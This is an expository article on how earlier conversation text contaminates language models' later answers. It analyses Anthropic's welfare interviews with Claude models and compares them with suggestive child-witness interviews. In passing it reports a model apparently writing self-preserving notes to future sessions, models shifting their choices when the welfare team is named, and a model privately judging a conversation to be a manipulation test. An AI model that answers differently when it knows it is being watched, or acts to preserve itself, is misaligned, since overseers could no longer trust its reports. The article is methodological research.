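# Tracking provenance and contamination across turns in conversational AI research

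## How earlier text shapes a model's later answers

A large language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Researchers increasingly study such models by interviewing them about their preferences, arguing with them to see whether their opinions hold, or asking them to explain their own behaviour. These conversations can run for many turns, or messages from either side. If the researcher reveals what the study is about or pastes in an old transcript, the model's later answers may reflect that material instead of what the researcher set out to measure.

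The provenance of a piece of text is the record of where it came from, when it entered the conversation and what earlier text it derives from. Contamination occurs when material influences an answer but the researcher's conclusion assumes it did not. Computer scientists have long tracked provenance in file systems and databases, and *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) applies the same idea to chat messages.

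### What the model receives

A chat model ordinarily keeps nothing between calls. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, the application sends the full conversation with each request, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as independent and stateless. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so developers don't have to resend it. The model still works from the same text, and OpenAI bills all the earlier text in a chain of linked responses as input every time.

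The context is everything the model receives when it produces a response. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, writes it as C_t = (u₁, r₁, …, r_{t−1}, u_t), where the u's are user messages, the r's are the model's replies, and t counts exchanges, not single messages. The context also includes system instructions and other material. The model samples its response from a probability distribution, p(response | context), so the same context can produce different answers on different runs. Chatting does not update the model's parameters, so an earlier message can affect a later answer only through text that is still in the context, either the message itself or text it helped produce.

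Text enters a model's context from several sources, not all of them visible in the chat window. The application supplies system instructions, and on recent Claude models a developer can add new ones partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the opening ones. Users write messages and paste in material such as transcripts and articles. Products like ChatGPT and Copilot store facts and preferences from past conversations and bring them into new ones. Search systems add retrieved documents, and tools add their results.

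The researcher can also write the model's side of the conversation. According to Anthropic's guide, earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, so a model may receive text in the assistant role that it didn't write. The remaining source of earlier text is the model's own replies, which are included in the input at every later turn.

A copy of the visible chat is a poor record of the model's context. A Claude response can contain reasoning and tool-use blocks alongside its visible text, and during tool use the developer must send those blocks back unchanged. Some systems also replace older messages with a summary that mixes material from all of them. Şenol avoided these problems by putting the full context in each request and switching off server-side memory, retrieval and prompt rewriting, so the stored records were enough to reproduce what the model had received.

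### A twelve-turn interview

Suppose a researcher interviews a chat model over twelve turns to learn how it regards its own retirement, when its developer replaces it with a newer model. The researcher writes the odd-numbered turns and the model writes the even-numbered ones. At turn 5, the researcher states the hypothesis that models feel uneasy about retirement. At turn 9, the researcher pastes a transcript in which an older model asks its developer to preserve its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

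Each of these events is an injection, meaning that it puts outside material into the context. The term doesn't imply an attack here, as "prompt injection" does in computer security. A response is exposed to an injection if the injected material was in the context when the model produced the response, and clean with respect to that injection otherwise.

| Model's answer | What the researcher had just written | Hypothesis (turn 5) | Transcript (turn 9) |
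|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | What kind of work do you do? | clean | clean |
| Turn 4 | How do you regard being retired and replaced? | clean | clean |
| Turn 6 | I expect models to feel uneasy about this. Do you? | exposed | clean |
| Turn 8 | Which part of retirement matters most to you? | exposed | clean |
| Turn 10 | Here is what an older model said. Any comments? | exposed | exposed |
| Turn 12 | How do you regard being retired and replaced? | exposed | exposed |

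Calling an answer "clean" means little without saying what it is clean of, because the model had already read the hypothesis, though not the transcript, when it answered at turn 8. No answer in the table is exposed to the transcript alone, so a researcher who wants to know how the transcript affects a model that has not read the hypothesis needs a second interview that leaves the hypothesis out.

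Suppose the model expressed no preference about retirement at turn 4, then asked at turn 12 for its weights to be preserved. The researcher has to find out when the outside material entered the conversation, which answers came after it, and how much it changed them. A dated log shows when the material entered, and the table shows which answers followed, but neither shows how much the material changed those answers.

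An injection's influence is how far the distribution of responses moves when the researcher removes or replaces the injection and holds everything else fixed. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar notation for a shift in a model's stated beliefs, from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer and c the accumulated context. To measure the influence of a single injection, the researcher compares the distribution given c with the distribution given c without that injection.

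Earlier text can influence an answer without contaminating it. At turn 10, the researcher asked for comments on the transcript, so the transcript naturally shaped that answer. The influence becomes a problem if the researcher quotes turn 12 as the model's unprompted view.

### Why "after" does not mean "because of"

Two injections lie between turn 4 and turn 12, but they are not the only candidates for what changed the answer.

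A model that samples its answers may answer the same question differently by chance, even with no injection. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, accounted for this by comparing three arms. One arm asked each question once, another followed it with four neutral prompts such as a request for more detail, and a control arm asked the opening question five times in separate new conversations. The spread in the control arm estimates chance variation, and only movement beyond that spread counts as an effect of the conversation. The multi-turn arm covered only 15 questions per model, so the design is more useful than the findings. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, included a similar check. They reran some conversations with nothing edited to separate the effect of an edit from the effect of ordinary regeneration.

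The mere length of a conversation matters too. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked several states with probes, which estimate a state from a model's internal activations. The wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations between the first turn and the tenth, but by only 0.17 between the second and the tenth, so most of the drop came between the first two turns. Anyone who made a disclosure just after the first answer would have to account for that drop before attributing any change to the disclosure.

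Repeating a question also changes the context. When a researcher asks a question at turn 3 and again at turn 11, the repetition may suggest that the first answer was unsatisfactory.

The injection probably has no effect on some exposed answers. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used a language model to classify user messages in real multi-turn chats and found that 36.4% were self-contained, meaning a model could answer them without the earlier conversation. As a parallel in people, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a study by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. That study used survey-style experiments on people, and it would be risky to assume the same result for models.

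Models are likely to be more pliable. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that when simulated users argued for a position, the model kept the same verdict from turn 1 to turn 5 in only 31.5% of conversations. Five turns of argument put much more pressure on a model than one sentence about a hypothesis. But Geng and colleagues found that Grok 4, a 2025 model, changed 27.2% of its stated positions after reading long political texts, without any persuasion. A pasted transcript is more like that reading than like an argument.

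When earlier text does influence a model's answers, the most obviously relevant passage may not be the cause. Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most relevant to each survey topic, up to 200 of them, and tested the models again. With conservative texts, Grok 4's shift stayed between 83% and 90% however many sentences they masked. With progressive texts, the results varied in no consistent direction. So in the interview, deleting only the older model's request to preserve its weights may not remove the transcript's influence.

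### Direct and indirect effects

The transcript can affect the answer at turn 12 directly, because it is in the model's context at that turn, and indirectly, because it shaped the reply at turn 10, which is also in the context. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) shows that a model's earlier reply can affect its later answers. Changing a single token, Yes or No, in the models' own previous reply shifted the next answers of 22 models.

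Some invented numbers show how to separate the two effects. The researcher keeps turns 1 to 8 and the question at turn 11 fixed, and does the following:

1. Run turns 10 and 12 a hundred times with the transcript in place. The model asks for its weights to be preserved in 60 of the final answers.
2. Take those same hundred conversations, keep each reply at turn 10, swap the transcript for an unrelated one of equal length, and generate turn 12 again. The count is 45.
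3. Make the swap and generate both turn 10 and turn 12 again. The count is 20.

The total effect is 60 − 20 = 40 points. The direct effect is 60 − 45 = 15 points, because only the transcript differs between the first two runs. The other 25 points (45 − 20) come through the reply at turn 10. If the researcher had deleted only the transcript before turn 11, more than half of its effect would have remained.

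The sizes of the direct and indirect effects depend on which mixed run is used to calculate them. A fourth run keeps the transcript but uses replies at turn 10 that the model wrote without it. If that run gives 50, the direct effect is 50 − 20 = 30 and the indirect effect is 60 − 50 = 10. This split and the earlier one both add up to 40, but they differ because the transcript and the reply interact, so a researcher should report which one they used. The mixed runs are also slightly odd as conversations, since the reply at turn 10 comments on a transcript that is no longer there.

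An indirect effect can also pass through the researcher, whose next question depends on the model's earlier answers. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) studies experiments in which people talk to a chatbot. It imagines a therapist and an internet troll who are both randomly assigned a chatbot built to be uncivil. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll inflames it, so the same assignment produces two very different conversations. The same problem arises in the retirement interview, where the model is the subject and the researcher asks the questions. A researcher might naturally ask "Which part of retirement matters most to you?" at turn 7 if the model has just admitted to some unease, but would be unlikely to ask it if the model has denied any. Rerunning the interview with the recorded questions excludes this path. The researcher may want that, but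 the result is then the effect of the hypothesis given those questions, which can differ from its effect in a live interview.

### Taking the material out again

A researcher who regrets an injection might ask the model to disregard it, but the injected text stays in the context and the request is itself another injection. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on a task with three candidates, where the model should choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if none has priority. In one example, B has both priority and the highest score, and the user then withdraws the priority. B is still the right choice, but in such cases accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised this to 74.5%. When the withdrawal did call for a different answer, the models were right 93.1%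 of the time. Many of the errors were overcorrections, and "please ignore what I said at turn 5" could have the same effect in an interview.

Deleting the message removes more of its influence, but not all of it. Ohrimenko gives an example in which a user tells a small OpenAI model, "I live in Paris". Even if that message and the model's acknowledgement are deleted, a reader can still infer the city from two later replies. When the context was limited to the last five messages, the original message dropped out, but the final reply still reflected the location because an earlier reply had carried the information forward.

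Ohrimenko's definition covers such chains. A message taints every reply that had it in context, and every reply that had a tainted reply in context. The rule is deliberately strict, since it counts every reply the message could have influenced, whether or not it did. Under this rule, turn 12 stays tainted through turn 10 even if the researcher deletes turn 9. The researcher has to continue from the end of turn 8 to get an answer free of the transcript, and from turn 4 to get one free of the hypothesis.

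Opening a new conversation clears the whole context, but not what the model learned in training or any stored memory. If the product saved a note about the researcher's interest in retirement, the model may already have been exposed to that interest when it answers the first question of the new interview.

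## Anthropic's interviews with Claude models about their own situation

Anthropic runs interviews much like the invented one about retirement, asking its Claude models how they view their circumstances, including their replacement by newer models, their lack of memory between conversations and their encounters with abusive users. The company publishes the results in system cards, the long test reports that accompany new models. The interviews are part of its work on model welfare, the study of whether an AI system has experiences or interests that matter morally and, if so, how well it is faring. Anthropic considers the first question far from settled.

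The series began with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI sentience and welfare, also conducted its own interviews. Eleos returned for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found it much less suggestible than Opus 4 on welfare topics. Interviews with Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, came out in September and lists the interview questions in an appendix. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the welfare assessment of November's new model "contained few surprises". The Mythos Preview and Opus 5 interviews are the most useful for studying contamination because they include tests of leading interviewers, question wording and disclosure.

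### Why the interviewers doubt the answers

Anthropic says a model's account of itself may not reflect any stable state or preference, because the model may repeat phrases from its training data, express whatever feelings training rewarded, or follow the framing of the prompt. An interviewer can change the framing, but training has already affected the model before the interview begins.

Some answers look scripted. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 varied questions about its circumstances, 54% of its answers opened with "This is a question I". Mythos Preview was less formulaic, and no five-word sequence appeared in more than 8% of its answers.

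Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that 96.9% of the model's responses included a claim that its self-reports were unreliable because it cannot introspect well, and 74.1% included a suggestion that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic considers the second concern valid but doesn't treat its presence in the responses as evidence that training has distorted them, since the training data may contain a lot of discussion of the problem. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, disagrees and takes the constant warnings as strong, though not conclusive, evidence of distortion. Because nearly every response includes a warning, readers can't use the warnings to work out which responses to distrust.

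Comparing what a model reports with what it does is more informative. Eleos conducted 259 manual interviews with two intermediate snapshots of Mythos Preview (versions saved during training) and also ran automated tests of behaviour. Among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. But a snapshot had volunteered that it wrote "corporate positivity-speak" reluctantly, and a separate test by Eleos supported this. The model wrote such text without protest when instructed, but when told that the user didn't mind whether the tasks got done, it declined many of these and not other mundane tasks. Because the model had come up with the category itself, a leading question is unlikely to explain the result.

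### Interviewers who lead in opposite directions

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to conduct the main Mythos Preview interviews. There were about 850 interviews, around 50 on each of 17 aspects of Mythos Preview's situation. Anthropic prompted the interviewer to vary its style, persona and follow-up questions. One opening question was "How do you feel about your lack of long-horizon memory?" After each interview, Mythos Preview gave its overall view, suggested a change that might improve its situation, and rated its sentiment and its uncertainty on 7-point scales. It rated its sentiment as mildly negative in 43.2% of cases, neutral in 20.9% and mildly positive in 33.8%.

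Anthropic expanded the interviews for Opus 5 to 41 seed questions, with around 25 interviews on each. On questions about potentially negative aspects of its situation, Opus 5 gave an average rating of 4.66, where 4 is neutral and 5 is mildly positive.

A rating that comes after the interview is exposed to everything the interviewer wrote. To see how much a biased interviewer could matter, Anthropic ran two further types of interview, one with an interviewer prompted to lead the model in a positive direction and one with an interviewer prompted to lead it in a negative direction. (Leading questions suggest their own answers, which is a familiar hazard in interviews with children.) The measure is the difference between the two average ratings:

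gap = mean(rating | positive lead) − mean(rating | negative lead)

For Opus 5 the gap was 0.58 points, statistically tied with Opus 4.8 at 0.57 for the smallest of any model in the comparison.

Whether the 0.58-point gap between positively and negatively leading interviews is small depends on what the ratings are for. It is about a tenth of the scale's range, but Opus 5's average was only 0.66 points above neutral. If the two kinds of leading had equal and opposite effects, each would move the average by 0.29 points, and Opus 5 would stay above neutral. If only negative leading had an effect, it would lower the average to 4.08, almost exactly neutral. Comparing each type of leading interview with the ordinary ones would show which case is closer to the truth. An average over many questions can also hide a few topics on which the model is easily led.

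The model's answers also depend on how the interviewer leads or presses it. Mythos Preview tended to push back when it perceived the interviewer as too biased, so an obviously leading question might move its answers less than a subtle one. Eleos found that the model said it was uncertain when asked whether it was conscious, but usually gave a qualified yes when pressed for a more definite answer. Anyone quoting that yes should also include the earlier answer and say that the model was pressed.

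A bigger limitation is that the gap doesn't measure any effect that the two types of interview share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would rate its situation at 3.9 outside a welfare interview, that the interview setting adds 0.7, and that leading moves the rating by 0.3 in either direction. The two averages are then 4.9 and 4.3. Without the effect of the setting, they would be 4.2 and 3.6. The gap is 0.6 in both cases, even though the setting has raised the rating from roughly neutral to mildly positive.

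The Mythos Preview interviews all covered potentially concerning aspects of the model's situation, such as "filling a servile role with respect to humans". The same Claude model conducted every interview, and the model under study always had to suggest an improvement afterwards. Agreement between interviews is therefore not enough to show that a model holds a stable view, because the repeated setting might also produce it. This applies to Opus 5's average consistency score of 7.56 out of 10, given by a judge model on a scale where 8 means essentially the same position each time.

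### Naming the welfare team

One test of Mythos Preview varied one sentence of the setting. Anthropic asked the model to choose between a situation in which the company adopts a welfare measure the model had suggested in its interviews and one in which Claude does something slightly helpful, such as saving a user several hours of work.

Anthropic tried four wordings. The neutral wording asked only which situation the model preferred, and the default began, "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team". Another asked about preferences for future Claude models, and the last added a note that training may have led models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often three models chose the welfare measure under three of these wordings, after one correction.

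| Wording | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| Welfare team named | 83% | 80% | 45% |
| Note about training | 91% | 90% | 57% |

The correction concerns the last two figures for Mythos Preview. Anthropic first gives 83% for the wording that names the welfare team, but later in the same discussion gives 91% for that wording and 83% for the note about training. The later passage probably swaps the two figures. It reports "the same pattern" for the other two models, whose rates rise from the neutral wording to the welfare-team wording and again with the note. Their middle values, 80% and 45%, also match the welfare-team figures given earlier. The only order that fits both passages is 59% for the neutral wording, 83% for the welfare-team wording and 91% with the note.

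On that reading, naming the welfare team raised the rate by 24 points for Mythos Preview, 33 for Opus 4.6 and only 5 for Sonnet 4.6. The models kept the same order under every wording, so their ranking seems more reliable than any single percentage. The gaps between models are less reliable, since Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 12 points under the neutral wording and by 3 under the wording that named the welfare team.

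Repeating the question would not have revealed any of this. Anthropic asked each question 30 times, varying the phrasing and the order of the options, and Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. A researcher who saw only that figure could easily conclude that the preference was fixed.

The reason the sentence had such an effect is less clear. The model may have guessed which answer the team hoped for, or it may have taken the choice more seriously because someone could act on it. Only the first explanation would be a reason to discount the higher figure, but the percentages are consistent with both.

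Models can also respond to what a prompt leaves out. In a similar test, Opus 5 reasoned that it would refuse to harm users anyway, so it could choose the welfare measure without causing harm. Anthropic rewrote the prompt to rule out this reasoning and retested every model, warning that the results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Anyone comparing these percentages across models therefore needs to know which version of the prompt produced them.

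### One model, two estimates of its moral status

A moral patient is a being whose experiences or interests matter morally in their own right. In the automated interviews, Opus 5 gave an average probability of 41% that it is a moral patient, compared with 24% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also conducted three manual interviews in which Opus 5 could read internal documents about its development, a draft of its own system card and relevant technical papers, and could ask a researcher questions. Its estimates in these interviews were between 15% and 35%.

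Anthropic suggests that the difference may be due to anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls later estimates toward it. The interviewed instances (separate runs of the model) had read the Mythos 5 system card. Mowshowitz calls this "stacking the deck" and writes that access to the documents lowered the estimate.

The suggestion is plausible, since Mythos 5's 24% is one point below the midpoint of the 15% to 35% range. But the comparison can't establish that anchoring occurred, or even that the documents had any effect.

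Opus 5 had access to several documents, and any of them could have affected its estimate. The technical papers may have contained good reasons for a lower estimate, and a model that changes its answer because of a good argument isn't anchoring. If the draft card already included the results of the automated interviews, the instances had also seen the figure of 41%, which would have pulled their estimates up.

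The interviews also differed in form, and apparently in what they dwelt on. Anthropic attributes the 41% to a greater willingness to accept that something could be a moral patient without being conscious. In the manual interviews, Opus 5 focused on whether it has the functional properties that ground consciousness in humans. That difference could change the estimate without any anchor. If every conscious being is a moral patient, then:

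P(patient) = P(conscious) + P(not conscious) × P(patient | not conscious)

Suppose the model estimates a 25% chance that it is conscious, and a 20% chance that it is a moral patient if it is not conscious. The total chance that it is a moral patient is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40. If the conversation is only about consciousness and the model leaves out the second term, it will answer 25%.

Chance could also explain the difference. Anthropic gives a mean for the automated interviews and a range for the manual ones, which makes them hard to compare. A few high estimates could have raised the mean to 41% even if half of the automated interviews produced 35% or less. In that case, three interviews would all produce 35% or less one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), even if the documents had no effect.

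Anthropic has automated interviews without documents and manual interviews with them. Separating the effect of the interview method from that of the documents requires at least automated interviews with documents and manual interviews without them. Finding out whether the number itself was responsible requires further comparisons. The arms below would all use the same automated interviewer and ask for the estimate in the same words at the same turn, each in a new conversation.

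| Arm | What the model reads first | What the arm adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing extra | The starting estimate |
| B | Unrelated documents of the same length | Against A: the effect of reading at length |
| C | All the documents | Against B: the effect of their content |
| D | All the documents, with unrelated text in place of the Mythos 5 card | Against C: the effect of that card |
| E | All the documents, with every estimate of moral patienthood removed | Against C: the effect of the numbers |
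| F | All the documents, with Mythos 5's estimate changed to 60% | Against C: whether answers follow the number |

If Opus 5 anchored on the 24%, its estimates should be higher in arm F than in arm C. They should also be higher in arm E, unless removing the other estimates cancels the effect. If the estimates in C, E and F are similar and well below those in B, something else in the documents lowered them. Repeating A and C with a human interviewer would show whether the form of the interview matters.

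Three interviews in each arm would be too few to detect an effect of 10 points. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two arms of three has a standard error of about 12 points. With 100 interviews in each arm, the standard error is about 2 points.

Arm F also involves lying to the model, which a welfare team may refuse to do. Quoting a real but higher estimate would avoid the lie. For example, Mythos Preview's estimates in its manual interviews ranged from 5% to 40%.

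### Controlling what the model has read

Anthropic handled one kind of exposure more carefully in the manual interviews with Mythos Preview. The company recorded the concerns that came up in each of the three interviews, and only at the end of each one did it ask whether the model agreed with the concerns from the other two. Up to that point, none of the three could have picked up a concern from this comparison. (For the first interview to end with concerns from the third, the interviews must have overlapped or the researchers must have returned to them later.)

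This makes it possible to distinguish concerns the model raised itself from those it endorsed after someone else raised them. The published results list concerns that were "consistently ranked highly", such as the lack of a tool for ending conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, but they don't show how many of the three instances had mentioned each concern before the researchers brought it up. A count such as "raised in one interview, endorsed in the other two" would show this.

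Exposure to the draft system card was less controlled. Mythos Preview had access to the draft during these interviews and mostly agreed with its findings about the model's attitudes. That agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the model could read the findings first. The one reported disagreement is more informative. The draft described the model's hedging as excessive, and the model replied that the uncertainty was valid.

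Anthropic also interviewed snapshots of Opus 5 at regular intervals during training. It used a fixed set of 41 questions and asked them both individually and consecutively. Each time, it included a disclosure document in the context to inform the model why the interview was taking place and that Anthropic could not commit to acting on its responses.

When the model answers a question individually, it has read the disclosure document but none of the other questions. When the questions come one after another, by the thirtieth it has also read the 29 earlier questions and its own replies to them. The difference between its two answers to the same question therefore measures how much the earlier exchanges affect the later answer. Anthropic describes both methods but does not report that difference.

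The fixed questions and document make the snapshots easier to compare, since a change of questions can't explain shifts in the answers. Claude's acceptance of training and changes to its values fell from 7.4 to 6.3 on a 10-point scale over the reinforcement learning stage. The share of responses leaning towards no on whether Anthropic had the right to create Claude rose from 0% to 18%, then fell to 9% at release.

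But the same document can affect snapshots of a model differently. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model straightforwardly trusted the interview process. Later snapshots were neutral or distrustful and analysed at length why they should not trust it. The document's warning that Anthropic might not act on their answers may have contributed, but only interviews without the document could show whether it did.

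### Whether to inform the model

A more basic problem, according to Mowshowitz, is that how a model discusses its inner life depends heavily on the circumstances. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic may mistake what a model says in what is "rather clearly a welfare assessment" for its true view. If so, the good results for Opus 5 may mainly show that it is good at taking tests. Mowshowitz also worries that people who explore models through long informal conversations may likewise mistake one side of a model for the whole.

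One piece of evidence, which Mowshowitz calls a smoking gun, is weak. Opus 5 ranked persistent memory very low among possible welfare measures, yet it appeared to be writing notes to its future sessions to preserve itself. The evidence for this motive comes from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool produced the phrase "self-preservation" while the model was writing notes that its task allowed. Anthropic points out that the tool's output described the notes in the third person and expressed no desire to survive.

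The Mythos Preview assessments give the objection better support. Eleos reported that the model was calm about its ephemeral nature. An outside psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early snapshot, using a psychodynamic approach, which encourages a person to say whatever comes to mind, and found that aloneness and discontinuity were among the model's core concerns. The comparison is imperfect because the snapshots may have differed, and because the psychiatrist's sessions ran in four-to-six-hour blocks, each within a single context where replies could build on earlier ones. Still, the psychiatrist seems to have found more inner conflict by using an interview style that invites it.

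Naming the welfare team is the closest thing to a direct test of the objection, and it greatly changed the choices of two of the three models. Those choices were between hypothetical situations, though, and it is only a guess that naming the team would change the interview ratings as much.

One reason to tell the model more is that it may otherwise answer from false assumptions. Anthropic gave neither the interviewer nor the model extra information in the automated Mythos Preview interviews, and it warns that some conclusions may rest on "incorrect assumptions". For example, the model's most common request about memory was for a feature that users could control, and Anthropic notes that many deployed Claude instances already have one. Part of the misunderstanding may have come from the interviewer, since the sample opening question included the claim that the model lacked long-term memory.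 Material can therefore be injected through the interviewer's questions even when the interview includes no documents.

Informing the model seems clearly better when its answer depends on a checkable fact, such as whether it can remember users or end a conversation. The argument for informing it is weaker when it is estimating its own moral status, because no fact about deployment settles that question and an earlier model's estimate is just another opinion. A briefing could explain how Claude is trained and deployed but leave out earlier models' answers and draft conclusions. Interviewing some instances with that briefing and others without it, using the same questions, would show which views depend on missing facts.

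Neither group would answer Mowshowitz's objection, because both would still recognise a welfare interview. The same questions could be asked in an ordinary conversation, but that would hide the interview's purpose, which the disclosure document exists to explain. Hiding it may also fail. When a simulated user posing as a long-time meditator asked Mythos Preview about its consciousness, the model's replies treated the questions as sincere, while readouts of its internal activity described the conversation as a "sophisticated manipulation test".

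## Child witness interviews and State v. Michaels

Courts and psychologists worried about leading questions long before researchers began interviewing language models. In many child sexual abuse cases the child's account is the main evidence, so an interviewer can help convict an innocent person by supplying the answers, or leave a child with an abuser by asking too little. The prosecution of Margaret Kelly Michaels, a nursery teacher in New Jersey, led to a court procedure for deciding whether a child's account is still usable after bad questioning.

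### The Wee Care interviews

Michaels worked at the Wee Care nursery in Maplewood for seven months, until April 1985. That spring, a nurse was taking a four-year-old boy's temperature rectally when he said that his teacher did the same at nap time. His mother reported the remark, and investigators then questioned nearly every child Michaels could have had contact with. The children's accounts came to include bizarre and even impossible acts. In 1988 a jury convicted Michaels on 115 counts, and the trial court sentenced her to 47 years in prison.

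In *State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (1994), the Supreme Court of New Jersey had transcripts of 39 interviews with 34 children, about half of the children the state's child protection agency had questioned. Investigators asked 29 of these children questions that indicated or strongly suggested that sexual acts had taken place. They told 15 that "Kelly" was in jail because she had done bad things to children, and told 17 that other children had already reported bad things. They encouraged accusations, discouraged denials and gave mock police badges to children who cooperated.

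In places, the transcripts show where a child's answer came from. A detective asked a three-year-old girl whether Kelly had ever told her she could turn into a monster, and the girl said yes. When he asked what Kelly had told her, the girl replied that Kelly was going to turn into a monster. In another interview, an investigator asked a four-year-old boy whether Kelly had abused him with a fork. The boy said he didn't know and had forgotten. The investigators promised he could leave once he told them what she had done, then asked what she had used. He answered, "The fork." The last question doesn't suggest a fork when read on its own, but an investigator had already mentioned one.

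Elsewhere the record does not include the source of a statement. During one interview the recording stopped, apparently while a girl showed the investigators the school piano. When it resumed, an investigator told her that she had said Kelly did a lot of bad things to the children. The transcript does not show whether she had said so unprompted, or at all. The gap at the start of the case is much larger. The prosecutor's office learned of the allegations on 1 May 1985, but the child protection agency's investigator did not begin taping until 19 June, and some of the original notes no longer existed.

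Some children resisted. When an investigator asked a six-year-old boy about body parts on a doll, he said, "Stop teaching me this stuff." He never implicated Michaels. The investigator had told him that if his account matched the other children's, it would show they were all telling the truth. Matching accounts prove little when investigators have told children what their friends said and the children have probably also talked to each other.

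### What the taint hearing requires

The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed the conviction in *State v. Michaels* (1993) because the State's expert had exceeded the limits on expert testimony, and it would have done so even without the interviews. New Jersey let experts explain why abused children may delay reporting abuse or take back what they said, but not diagnose abuse from a child's behaviour. The expert had also given parents a checklist of behavioural changes to consider when recalling the time of the alleged abuse, so the parents' memories may have been contaminated too. *The Child Witness and the Presumption of Authenticity After State v. Michaels* (Manshel, 1996) lists two further grounds for the reversal, the improper use of closed-circuit television for the children's testimony and the suggestive interviews.

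The Appellate Division added that if the State wanted to retry Michaels, a judge would first have to hold a hearing on whether the questioning had made the children's evidence too unreliable to use. The state supreme court took up only this point and upheld it by seven votes to none. The hearing works as follows:

1. The defendant must produce "some evidence" that suggestive or coercive questioning led to the child's statements. The defendant goes first because the law presumes children to be no more and no less reliable than other witnesses.
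2. The State must then prove that the statements or testimony are reliable enough to outweigh the effects of the questioning. It must do so by clear and convincing evidence, a standard below the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt.
3. Both sides may call experts on how suggestive the questioning was, but not on whether a particular child is credible.
4. The judge decides for each child, and may admit only part of an account. The jury then decides how much weight to give whatever the judge admits, without reference to the judge's ruling.

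The test for taint is whether the questioning created a substantial likelihood of "irreparably mistaken or false recollection" of facts that bear on guilt. The court named factors that could justify a hearing, including repeated leading questions, a biased interviewer, a lack of spontaneous recall, criticism of the accused, threats, bribes, and references to what other children had said. It also listed the failure to videotape or otherwise document the first interviews, so investigators can't protect a case by keeping no record.

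New Jersey's test is less strict than Ohrimenko's rule for chat messages, under which a message taints every reply that had it in context. A leading question does not disqualify a child's testimony in New Jersey, but it can shift the burden of proof to the side that wants to use the answer. The State may meet that burden by showing that the questioning did not affect the child's memory, or by pointing to independent signs that the account is reliable.

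Manshel argues that the ruling creates a new evidentiary barrier. This is partly right, since the court itself called it a "somewhat extraordinary step" to assess reliability before a witness testifies. The court reasoned that a child whose memory has changed will sincerely believe the new version, so a jury is unlikely to notice anything wrong. New Jersey already required similar hearings for witnesses who remembered events only under hypnosis.

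No court decided whether any of the Wee Care testimony met the rule's standard, because prosecutors dropped the case in December 1994, after Michaels had spent five years in prison. They told the judge that some witnesses were unavailable and some families refused to take part again, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sex Abuse Charges Dropped Against Day-Care Teacher*. New Jersey courts have continued to apply the rule, and it does not always exclude the child's account. In one later case, a defendant asked a judge to suppress a child's recorded interview with a detective. The judge heard testimony, found that the detective had used none of the unreliable practices at issue in Michaels, and admitted the recording.

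### What experiments found

The Wee Care transcripts show what investigators asked, but not what the children would have said without those questions. Researchers can test the effect of such questions in experiments by staging an event and questioning different groups of children about it in different ways.

Leichtman and Ceci (1995), in *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*, drew on a Texas case in which a child's testimony had helped put a man on death row. The child's mother had often called the man bad, and adults had questioned the child repeatedly. The child later recanted, explaining that "the more questions I was asked, the more confused I became", and the man eventually went free.

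In the experiment, a stranger named Sam Stone visited nursery classes for about two minutes. He said hello, remarked on the story the teacher was reading, walked round the room and left. The 176 children, aged three to six, were split into four groups. Before the visit, one group heard twelve stories about how clumsy Sam was. A second group had four suggestive interviews after the visit, with questions such as whether Sam had dirtied a teddy bear on purpose or by accident. A third group had both, and a control group had neither. The control group and the group that heard only the stories had four neutral interviews instead.

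Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child to describe everything that had happened, then asked about a ripped book and a dirty teddy bear. Sam had not touched either. If a child claimed to have seen him rip the book or dirty the bear, the interviewer gently challenged the claim. The results below are for the three- and four-year-olds. The first column gives a share of children, and the others are mostly shares of answers.

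| Group | Raised it unprompted | Said it happened when asked | Said they saw it | Kept to it when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Stories only | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
| Suggestive interviews only | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Both | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |

The stories alone did not lead any child to accuse Sam unprompted, but adding them to the suggestive interviews more than doubled the rate of unprompted accusations. An injection that seems harmless when tested alone can therefore make another one stronger. To detect this, researchers need to test each injection alone and both together.

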